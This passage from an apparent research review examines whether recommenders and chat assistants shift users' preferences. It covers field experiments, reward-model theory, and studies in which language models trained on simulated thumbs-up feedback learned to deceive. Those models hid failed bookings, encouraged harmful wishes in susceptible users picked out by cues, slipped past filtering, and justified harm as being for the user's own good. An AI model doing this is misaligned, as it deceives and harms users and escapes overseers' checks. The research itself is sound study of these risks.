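Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, so the effect on people who saw one because of the campaign must have been much larger than the average effect. Luo and colleagues estimate that these people's late-night use rose by an amount equal to 93% of the average user's. That average includes the roughly one-third of users who never opened the app at night that week. The people who received reminders already used the app at night, so the rise relative to their own usual use was probably smaller.

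The proposed explanation centres on what the recommender learned:

1. Before the campaign, the recommender underestimates some users' interest in celebrity content and rarely shows it to them.
2. Because these users rarely see such videos, they produce almost no evidence that would correct the estimate.
3. The bonus puts a celebrity in the feed, and some of them watch.
4. The recommender revises its estimate and continues to show related videos after the bonus has ended.

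To test this, Luo and colleagues split the number of videos played in each category into the number recommended and the share of those that users played. Recommendations shifted towards categories popular with fans of celebrity content. In the eight weeks after the campaign, gaming videos took up a 3.9% larger share of the treatment group's feeds than of the control group's, and videos about books a 2.4% smaller share. Users also played a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, but this increase was not significantly related to how close the category was to celebrity content. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been greatest in the closest categories. Time spent on live streams, which the altered ranking did not cover, did not change.

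Some details fit the explanation less well. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than gaming's share. The ranking also depends on the time of day, and the treatment group watched more at night, so part of the shift could have come from the ordinary difference between night-time and daytime feeds rather than from relearning. Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes in people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The averages follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

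They describe the recommender as discovering a preference that users already had. But the logs would look the same if users had acquired the taste during weeks of altered feeds, and nobody asked them what they liked. We also can't tell from the logs whether users welcomed the extra viewing. A video watched at 3 a.m., like Alice's fast food order, may be what the person wants or what they had hoped to resist.

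### Switching a feed on and off

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 American users for three months around the 2020 presidential election. For a randomly chosen group, they moved down every post from friends, pages and groups that probably shared the user's politics. Posts from these sources made up 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The researchers surveyed users on eight attitudes, including feelings about the two parties, evaluations of the candidates and belief in false claims. They found no detectable change in any of them and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

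When their feeds showed fewer like-minded posts, people partly compensated by engaging with a higher proportion of the ones they still saw. Someone looking only at that rate might have concluded that people's taste for such posts had grown.

In another 2023 experiment, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the algorithmic one. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that this had no significant effect on affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own political side and the other one. In its own comparison on Twitter, people felt better about their own side and worse about the other after reading tweets selected for engagement than after reading those from a chronological feed. They reported their feelings immediately after each tweet, so the result may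 describe a passing reaction.

An experiment that turns an algorithm off can detect only effects that fade once it is off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could also test the effect of turning one on, because about a quarter of their participants had been using X's chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

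Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policies and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For instance, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party identification and affective polarisation did not change. Turning the algorithm off for existing users had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes.

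The findings from Facebook and X barely conflict. The Facebook study could not rule out effects smaller than 0.12 standard deviations, and polarisation did not change in either experiment. Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook study also removed content that people had been seeing for years, which resembles the half of the X experiment that found no effect.

Turning the algorithm off also provides indirect evidence about whether its influence lasts. If the influence wore off within seven weeks, people leaving the algorithmic feed should have moved about 0.12 standard deviations in a liberal direction. They moved an estimated 0.02 in a conservative direction. The P value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 (positive is conservative), and this excludes a full reversal. Either the influence persists or the algorithm never influenced these people that much.

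Gauthier and colleagues favour the view that the effect persists, and suggest that it does so through the accounts people follow. By the end of the experiment, 11.7% of the people newly switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the people who switched had then gone back to a chronological feed, that feed would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. People who left the algorithmic feed kept following the same kinds of account as before.

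Still, nobody in the experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off again. Persistence is inferred from two groups who had chosen different feeds beforehand. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not change the results, but the groups could differ in other ways, such as how much control they want over what they read. Turning the algorithm off again for the group newly switched to it would have tested persistence directly.

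Even if opinions last, they may depend on the accounts people follow. A person might hold a view for months because the same activists keep appearing in their feed, then drop it soon after unfollowing them. An evaluator could test this by turning off the algorithm for all participants and restoring only some people's original follow lists.

### Assistants that remember

A recommender chooses from what other people have made, but a chat assistant can write an answer to suit one person's opinions. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI tells users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Staiman and Zhou, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, summarise studies in which people received advice about conflicts with others. Sycophantic advice made them less willing to take responsibility or repair the conflict, and increased their preference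 for the assistant.

Someone who decides not to apologise after consulting a sycophantic assistant may value the friendship as much as before but be surer of being right, which is a change of belief. Their liking for the assistant is closer to a changed preference. It also makes sycophancy hard to correct through customer feedback, because the people whose judgement has suffered are more inclined to choose that assistant again.

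An assistant usually adapts to a person without any change to the underlying model. According to Staiman and Zhou, the software often adds saved notes, earlier conversations and custom instructions to each new request. They describe a 2026 study, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, that used two weeks of real interactions from 38 people to compare five models with and without information about the user. The models often agreed with users more when they had this information. A condensed profile of the user produced the largest increase in three of the five models, while one model showed no significant change.

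These results concern how the assistant adapts to the user. They show that a user's history can make a model more agreeable, and that the effect depends on how the software stores that history, but they do not show that any of the 38 people changed their minds as a result.

An assistant's stored notes about a user can also lead it to collect data that seems to confirm them. Suppose an assistant has noted that a user likes short answers, so it gives 90 short answers and 10 long ones. The user likes both kinds equally and accepts 80% of each. The log now contains 72 accepted short answers and 8 accepted long ones, which looks like a nine-to-one preference. Dividing each count by the number offered gives 80% for both kinds and removes the apparent preference, much as Luo and colleagues separated what the platform recommended from what users chose to play. But a memory that consists only of the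 sentence "prefers short answers" doesn't record what the assistant offered.

Notes about opinions could do more harm than notes about length. Staiman and Zhou warn that an assistant may store a researcher's tentative hypothesis as a fact, word its searches accordingly and rank supporting sources first. The researcher then reads the results as independent support and becomes more confident, which gives the assistant a firmer opinion to store. They present this as a risk to guard against and report no measurement of it.

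Writing aids raise a similar difficulty. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed built on the ideas of an opinionated assistant, but their writing is behaviour and doesn't show whether they came to agree with the assistant. To find out, a researcher would have to ask them some time later, with no suggestions on the screen, and compare their answers with those of people whose assistant's suggestions had expressed the opposite opinion or none.

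Some people talk to companion chatbots daily for weeks or months. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have turned to it more. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some people to use a companion and others not to. But loneliness is not a preference, so they would also need to measure preferences, for example by asking people before and after whether they would rather spend a free evening with the chatbot or with a friend.

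### What simulations add

In a simulation, researchers can follow the feedback loop between users and a recommender for as long as they like and turn each part on or off. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) built such a simulation in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, using the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Each time a simulated user chooses an item, they take it from the recommender's list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise they choose from a set of their own. At regular intervals, the recommender retrains on everything the users have chosen, including the items it suggested.

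When Barlacchi and colleagues held the adoption rate constant in their simulation, individual users' consumption became less varied over time under every recommender they tested. Yet at the end of the simulation, users with higher adoption rates could appear to have more varied consumption than users with lower rates. A study that compares heavy and light users of a recommender at one moment could therefore find that it broadens people's choices even while those choices are narrowing.

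How far this applies to real people depends on how the simulated users choose for themselves. When they do, they pick from a set made up of 40% items popular with everyone, 40% items they have often chosen before, and 20% unfamiliar items. Once a listener accepts a suggested song, it enters their history, and they may later pick it on their own. The model therefore assumes that accepting a suggestion affects later choices, and the simulation shows the consequences of that assumption.

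In simulations published in 2022, Carroll and colleagues gave artificial users preferences that recommendations could change. They then scored the recommendations by three standards.

| Whose preferences set the score | Recommender trained for long-term engagement | Same, with a penalty for inducing shifts |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at each moment, under that recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
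| Those the user would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender was the better of the two when judged by the preferences it had helped to produce, but its recommendations were worth almost nothing by the preferences users started with. The researchers chose how susceptible these users were, so the figures don't measure how much a real recommender changes people. They do show that a satisfaction score can look excellent when the recommender has changed the preferences behind it. An ordinary engagement log contains only the score based on the changed preferences.

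Simulations can also suggest when a field experiment may mislead. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* estimates that a chronological feed would lower engagement on average but raise it in about a third of months. If that is right, whether a seven-week trial finds that engagement rises or falls could depend on the month it starts.

### Which of these changes are changes in preference

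Few of the experiments on people had them rank or rate the same options, which is what it takes to show a changed preference.

| Experiment | People and duration | What moved | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adomavicius and colleagues, television comedy | 206, one session | Stated taste, by 0.71 standard deviations between high and low predictions | Whether the rating would return to normal without the number in view |
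| Cheung and colleagues | 30, laboratory sessions | Stated taste, by 0.55 to 0.78 points out of nine | Whether people would rate the same songs differently later |
| Luo and colleagues | 200,000, one week and eight weeks of follow-up | Exposure and late-night use, by 14.75% and later 3.6% | Whether users' tastes changed or the feed served existing ones better |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377, three months | Exposure, with no detectable change in eight attitudes | Whether effects smaller than 0.12 standard deviations exist |
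| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965, seven weeks | Opinions, by 0.12 standard deviations, and accounts followed | Whether new opinions outlast a return to the old feed |
| CHI study described in The Scholarly Kitchen | 38, two weeks | How often models agreed with the user | Whether the users changed |

The ratings experiments come closest in form because everyone judged the same episode or the same songs. They show that a displayed number can change a stated preference within minutes. The evidence that it changes anything more durable is poor. The television experiment also gives a reason to doubt it, because the prediction influenced ratings just as much when viewers saw it too late for it to affect their viewing.

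The X experiment gives better evidence of a lasting change. For one outcome, participants ranked the same policy areas by priority, and people newly exposed to the algorithm gave conservative priorities 0.11 standard deviations more weight. Because exposure was randomized, this difference is a shift caused by the algorithm relative to the chronological feed. It is less clear whether their values changed. A person who has spent seven weeks reading posts about crime may rank crime higher because they now believe there is more of it, while caring about safety exactly as much as before.

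## When a training objective rewards changing the user

The experiment showed that X's algorithm moved people's opinions, but not why. A system that ranks posts by expected clicks may change its readers by accident, as any newspaper does, or its training may favour the change because readers click more once they have changed. Better training will tend to enlarge the change only if the change is rewarded.

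Before building a system, a designer can check whether an objective rewards changing the user by working out what the best possible policy would do under that objective. The dynamic-reward model that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2024 can be used for this.

### A scoring rule that can change

The standard model of sequential decisions, a Markov decision process, has a rule for what each action leads to and a single reward function. The dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP) adds Θ, the set of cognitive states the user could be in, and gives each state θ its own reward function *R*θ. The rule for what happens next becomes

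*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ),

which is the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action. Since the action is one of the inputs, the AI can affect which reward function the user will have next.

The same event can now have several scores. Alice's fast food scores badly by the reward function she had when she asked for help and well by the one she has when she orders it. A designer could treat Alice's state of mind as part of the situation so that one reward function covers everything, but this would still be a choice about whose judgement counts. Under such a function, fast food is bad when she is resolute and good when she is not. Carroll and colleagues argue that the most natural reading of this judges each moment only by what Alice wants at that moment and ignores what she thinks about it at other times.

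A case is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the user could come to have. To find the best policy under one of these functions, the designer uses that function to score every step, including steps at which the user would have had a different one. If the same policy is best under every function, the AI can follow it. In an ambiguous case, someone has to choose among policies that are best under different functions.

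In the model, a cognitive state also includes beliefs and emotions, so a change in reward function is not always a change in preference. For example, a person who has just eaten breakfast will give a second breakfast a low score. Carroll and colleagues think it reasonable to exclude hunger and changes in belief, but doubt that anyone can separate them cleanly from changes in preference in practice.

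### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it puts him in an influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| Bob's state | Score if the AI does nothing | Score if the AI shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

The appendix lists these values for a mathematically identical example about a personal trainer. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see conspiracy content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but once influenced he always wants it. No policy satisfies both preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

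Recommenders usually learn from clicks or viewing time, which reflect what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding objective real-time reward. It is one of eight they compare, and it maximises the expected value of

Σ *R*θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1.

Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H*. Showing the content every time earns −100 at the first step, which Bob judges in his natural state, and 100 at each of the remaining *H* − 1 steps, for a total of 100*H* − 200.

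| Horizon | Do nothing | Show the content every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

According to the paper's main text, influence is optimal only at horizons of three steps or more. A table in the appendix lists it as optimal at every horizon, which is inconsistent with the values.

A stronger initial dislike would only delay the result. If the first video scored −1,000, influencing Bob would produce a higher total reward from 13 steps onwards, and an AI that recommends several videos a day would reach that point within a week.

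The arithmetic assumes that a point means the same to Bob in both states, which is disputable. If Bob hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should arguably grow with the horizon until influencing him no longer increases the total score. But the influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two would keep raising their scores forever.

Influencing the user can increase an AI's total reward even when the user would rather it did nothing, both before and after being influenced. In another example from the appendix, the user scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in their ordinary state, and 25 and 20 once influenced. Over ten steps, an AI that does nothing scores 50. One that influences the user for nine steps and does nothing on the tenth scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the influenced user gives both options higher scores. An assistant trained on star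 ratings could gain in the same way by making its users more generous raters, without serving them any better.

### When influence is bound to pay

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by it changes the user's preferences compared with inaction. Carroll and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 1, that real-time reward creates one at every sufficiently long horizon under these conditions:

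- The model is finite, and every action has a certain result.
- The user has two possible reward functions and starts with the first.
- The user acquires the second only if the AI takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and never goes back.
- After the change, some policy earns a higher long-run average per step than any policy that never makes the change.

In the proof, the AI may give up some reward to change the user, but only for a limited number of steps. After that, it earns slightly more reward per step on average, so over enough steps the total gain must exceed the initial loss. In Bob's case, the AI gives up 200 once and then gains an extra 90 per step. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because he returns to his natural state whenever the AI does nothing, but the same reasoning applies.

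The condition about average reward matters most in practice. It is met if the changed user is easier to satisfy, even if the user isn't vulnerable and the change isn't harmful. Real people have more than two states of mind and respond less predictably than the theorem assumes, so the theorem gives a reason to check real systems for this incentive but doesn't prove that it exists in them.

### What a longer horizon does

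Long horizons can create an incentive to influence the user, but shortening the horizon does not always reduce it, as an example from the appendix shows. At the start, the AI commits to either influencing the user or leaving them alone. Influence takes two steps to work, and the AI scores −10 on each. It then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually going below zero, as if a novelty were wearing off. Leaving the user alone earns 1 per step.

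| Horizon | Influence | Leave alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | The AI has no time to change the user |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | It can change the user, but this does not pay |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence pays |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence still pays |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | The later losses make influence a mistake |

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since an AI cannot discover a ten-step method of persuasion in five-step training episodes. It also gives the AI time to regain the reward it lost by influencing the user. But any later losses also count toward the total, and they may outweigh the gain. In this example, shortening the horizon from 16 steps to 10 would create an incentive to influence the user where there was none.

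In an everyday example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets more reward than news at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting user gives the system 2 points for a news story and 3 for clickbait, but that after one piece of clickbait the system can never get more than 1 point per step. A system with a horizon of one picks the clickbait and gets at most 12 points over ten steps. A system that looks at least two steps ahead every time it chooses will keep showing news and get 20. The short-sighted system changes the user in a way that lowers even its own total reward, because it considers only the immediate gain.

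YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to reveal the downsides of clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn how to make people watch compulsively.

A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. In 2016, YouTube chose each video according to how long it expected the user to keep watching in that session. Such a system plans only one choice ahead. But it is trained on sessions that its previous version helped to produce, so each round of retraining improves on that version's whole sequence of choices. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining converges on the policy that long-horizon training would have found. The effective horizon becomes the length of a session, or a month if the system predicts whether users will still be using it in a month. Real recommenders only approximate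 this, because predictions are imperfect, users change for other reasons, and companies filter and reorder the results.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The worry is older than the dynamic-reward model. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by learning more about its users, as the designers intend, or by shifting its audience towards people whose clicks are easier to predict. They call the incentive to shift the audience hidden as long as the system does not act on it. A change in the training method can reveal the incentive, so a system that has behaved well for years might start influencing its users after what looks like a technical upgrade. They proposed managing the incentives themselves, because this could rule out whole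 classes of manipulation that nobody had anticipated.

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyzed the incentive to change users with causal influence diagrams, which map how a system's decisions can affect its reward. They then trained a simulated media recommender with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The recommender learned a policy that changed its simulated users' content preferences. Because the researchers decided how those users would respond, the simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can find such a strategy where one exists, but not that one exists for real users.

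### Language models trained on simulated approval

Training a chat assistant on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks appeals to companies because the data are free, keep coming, and reflect what customers like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what such training can lead to, mainly using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training.

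1. The model replies to simulated users, each in a new situation.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated model then starts the next round.

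The researchers wrote about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, using another language model to generate them.

| Setting | What earns approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as to drink, gamble or steal | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool has failed, which the user cannot see | Claim success, ask for irrelevant details or talk the user out of the trip |
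| Action advice | The good time that an undecided user has after trying something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with any view, however extreme |

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none outside the action-advice and political settings. The same thing happened with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. These conversations contained only one or two model replies, so a short horizon did not prevent the harmful behaviour.

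Users in the therapy setting would probably not all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also trained models on mixed populations, in which only some users did. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to bad advice, and that giving it gains one point from a susceptible user and loses one from anybody else. Giving it to everyone would change the average score by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while giving it only to susceptible users would add 0.02. Training therefore pushes the model to distinguish susceptible users from the rest.

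The model had brief notes about each user, and the notes on susceptible users called them gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues worried that this made susceptible users too easy to identify. In a follow-up where half the users were susceptible, they removed that clue and made favourite colour the only difference between the two groups' notes. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with users described as gullible. This may be because a model with safety training is more careful with users described that way.

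In another follow-up, susceptible users and other users began with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. Anything that reveals how a person gives feedback can therefore serve as a cue, including the notes a real assistant keeps to personalise its answers.

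No real people took part, and some of the assumptions are artificial. For instance, the booking tool fails every time, and the harmful choices in the action-advice setting turn out to be enjoyable. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give feedback of this kind. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, from about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the real people checking their answers.

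A more important limitation for the question of preference drift is that the experiments don't test whether training would find ways to change what people approve of. They are good evidence that training can find manipulative ways to earn approval. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" because the model exploited flaws in the way users already gave feedback. It did not change their reward functions. The simulated gambler who approves of encouragement, for example, would have approved of it from the start. The experiments also don't test what Theorem 1 predicts about long horizons. The researchers tried up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but training was too unstable at that length for the result to mean much.

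### Safeguards that fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, which made little difference even when these were 75% of the total. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. Three versions of this filter used a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they used the conversations it rejected as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every setting.

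In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking if they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such weather. This also earned approval, and the filter often missed it, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions explicitly classed hiding an error as deception.

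In the therapy setting, filtering failed in a different way. The filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. It had trained only on borderline cases that passed the filter. If the slightly more indulgent reply tended to score higher in those cases, the model may have learned that more indulgence is better and become more indulgent than anything in its training data.

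Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original, presumably because the test questions did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety examples even improved the test scores of a model that still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

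*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that, for a chatbot in public use, a model that predicted thumbs-up clicks ranked new versions much as the developers' main measure of quality did, but was unsuitable as a direct training target. People tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so the predictor rewarded flattery. They often skip the button after a clarifying question and click it after the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Approval rates also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor's scores could depend on the type of request instead of the quality of the reply. After a failed experiment, the developers kept these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

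The predictor had learned when people click as well as what they like, so training directly on it would have rewarded both. This could explain flattery even if no one enjoys being flattered.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a widely used assistant began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

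During training, several reward signals score each response, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment is that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Because the memory and data changes may have contributed, the case does not isolate the effect of training on thumbs-up clicks.

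The update generally scored well on the company's own test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically, and the company went ahead because of the positive results. The user trial measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences between pairs of responses and patterns of use. The first two are forms of approval, which was also part of what the training rewarded. If a model has learned to win approval by flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement on a test of approval.

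In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The problem is the same as with clickbait, because a click on one reply does not measure how a month of flattery affects someone's judgement. But a longer-term measure would not automatically be safer, since measuring whether people still use the assistant a month later could reward it for making them dependent.

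OpenAI reports no measurement of whether users changed during those few days. The case is evidence that a company can unintentionally train and release a sycophantic assistant, but not that the assistant changed its users.

### Incentives without intent

One objection is that nobody at these companies is trying to manipulate anyone, and in OpenAI's case the evidence supports this. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for model behavior has a whole section against sycophancy. Carroll similarly says that the objective in the experiments from the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, getting a thumbs-up from users, seems reasonable enough.

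An influence incentive is a property of the objective, so it can exist whatever the designers or the system intend. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, even an objective that rewards only random behaviour creates an influence incentive if that behaviour happens to change people's preferences. Other researchers use a narrower definition, under which the influence must itself be a way to raise the reward. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader one because side effects can also do harm.

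A designer will still want to know which kind of incentive a system has, because only the narrower kind makes training favor gaining more influence. The designer could test this by training a second copy of the system on simulated users whose preferences cannot change. If both copies choose the same actions, the influence is probably a side effect. If the original accepts lower reward early on to change its users and the second copy does not, the original is probably changing them because doing so raises its later reward.

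A system can have an incentive to change its users without acting on it, because the definition concerns the best possible policies, and training may never find them. Carroll and colleagues consider it an open question whether today's recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies. To find out whether a particular system acts on the incentive, an evaluator has to compare its users with a baseline.

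A system's stated reasons are a poor guide to whether its advice is harmful. Williams and colleagues had a model from the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and rarely expressed an openly harmful motive. Training had not rewarded or penalised written reasoning, so this habit had developed as a by-product. An evaluator who looked only for signs of bad intent would have missed most of the harmful replies.

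## Deciding which changes in the user are acceptable

Assistive AI often has to change its users to do its job, just as a physiotherapist has to change how patients move. Carroll and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. An evaluator who has measured an induced shift, and knows whether training rewarded it, still has to judge whether it was acceptable. Preventing all change is not a safe answer either. Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

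### Bob and Diana

The dynamic-reward model cannot determine which changes are acceptable. Its example of Bob and the conspiracy videos has the same structure as another in which an AI personal trainer can either nudge Diana to exercise or do nothing. While Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, she does not want a nudge. Once exercise has energised her, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

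Diana's scores are identical to Bob's. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to get Diana off the couch. No rule that uses only the states, actions and scores can give both answers. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a right behaviour, it may be impossible to identify from the mathematical structure.

Adding more facts to the model, such as that the videos are false and the exercise is healthy, might distinguish the cases. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant. Somebody would also have to decide which of the added facts count. Diana's case is less clear than it looks, because she may be tired for a good reason and entitled to an evening on the couch.

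### Asking the user before and after

The simplest outside standard is whether the user would have approved of the change before it happened. This standard protects Bob, but it shares a weakness with resolute choice, a rule that tells a person to pick the plan that best serves their present preferences and then stick to it. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, objects that anyone who could make a plan for their whole life would never again be entitled to act on a new preference. Following the earlier self's preferences can also make the later self miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

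The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler instead use the person's later judgment to evaluate nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice, such as listing the healthier dishes first. Under their "as judged by themselves" test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given time to reflect, full information and no lapses in reasoning.

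Sunstein himself, with the philosopher L. A. Paul, later raised a problem with this test. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) illustrates it with someone who prefers to remain child-free until a government nudges them into adopting. They come to love the child and are glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test, even though it produced the love their approval is based on.

A user's approval after a change is evidence that the change was good only if users are less likely to approve of bad changes. Suppose that 90% of the people an AI has helped say they are glad of the change, as do 30% of the people it has harmed. If an evaluator thinks help and harm equally likely and then hears that a user is glad, they should raise the probability that the AI helped from 50% to 75%. But an AI trained on approval may have learned to leave people satisfied even when it harms them. If 85%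 of the people it has harmed also say they are glad, the evaluator should raise the probability only to 51%.

An obvious fix is to require approval both before and after the nudge. The person in the adoption example objected beforehand, so that nudge fails the test. Pettigrew uses invented numbers for how much two people value each kind of life to show that this test can go wrong too.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
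|---|---|---|
| Happy adopter, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy adopter, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy adopter, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy adopter, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy adopter prefers being a parent at both times, so nudging them towards it passes the test. But they end up with a life they value at 12, when they could have kept one they would still have valued at 120. An assistant could have a similar effect by making life without it seem worse. Users would want it both before and after getting it, but would be less satisfied with their lives overall. Asking them only whether they want to keep the assistant would not reveal this drop in satisfaction.

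### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a series of selves and average their values. In his example, the self making the decision gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self gets one-quarter. For the unhappy adopter, life as a parent is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than the 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge is illegitimate. For the happy adopter, life as a parent is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is more than the 12 for staying child-free.

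The nudge that Pettigrew introduced as seemingly illegitimate therefore counts as legitimate, and he accepts this result. The exact weights hardly matter here. If the future self has weight *w*, becoming a parent is the better option whenever 8(1 − *w*) + 128*w* is more than 12, which is true for any *w* above one-thirtieth. A very enthusiastic future self can determine the choice even with very little weight, and an AI may be able to produce that enthusiasm.

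Pettigrew places some limits on the weights. A person need give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, may have to give more to one who bears most of the consequences, and may give less to one they don't recognise as themselves. But none of these limits depends on how the later values came about. Carroll and colleagues add that if a person reassesses the weights at each decision, even reasonable weights could produce inconsistent plans.

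Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, rejects this kind of averaging. On his view, how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it, not on how they would have felt about it from some other life. He drew the same lesson in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) from the case of someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they don't.

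In Bykvist's example, someone leading life A rates it 0 and rates life B at −2. If they led life B, they would rate it 6 and life A 8. They prefer A whichever life they lead, but Bykvist holds that B is better for them, because they would like B while living it and would be indifferent to A.

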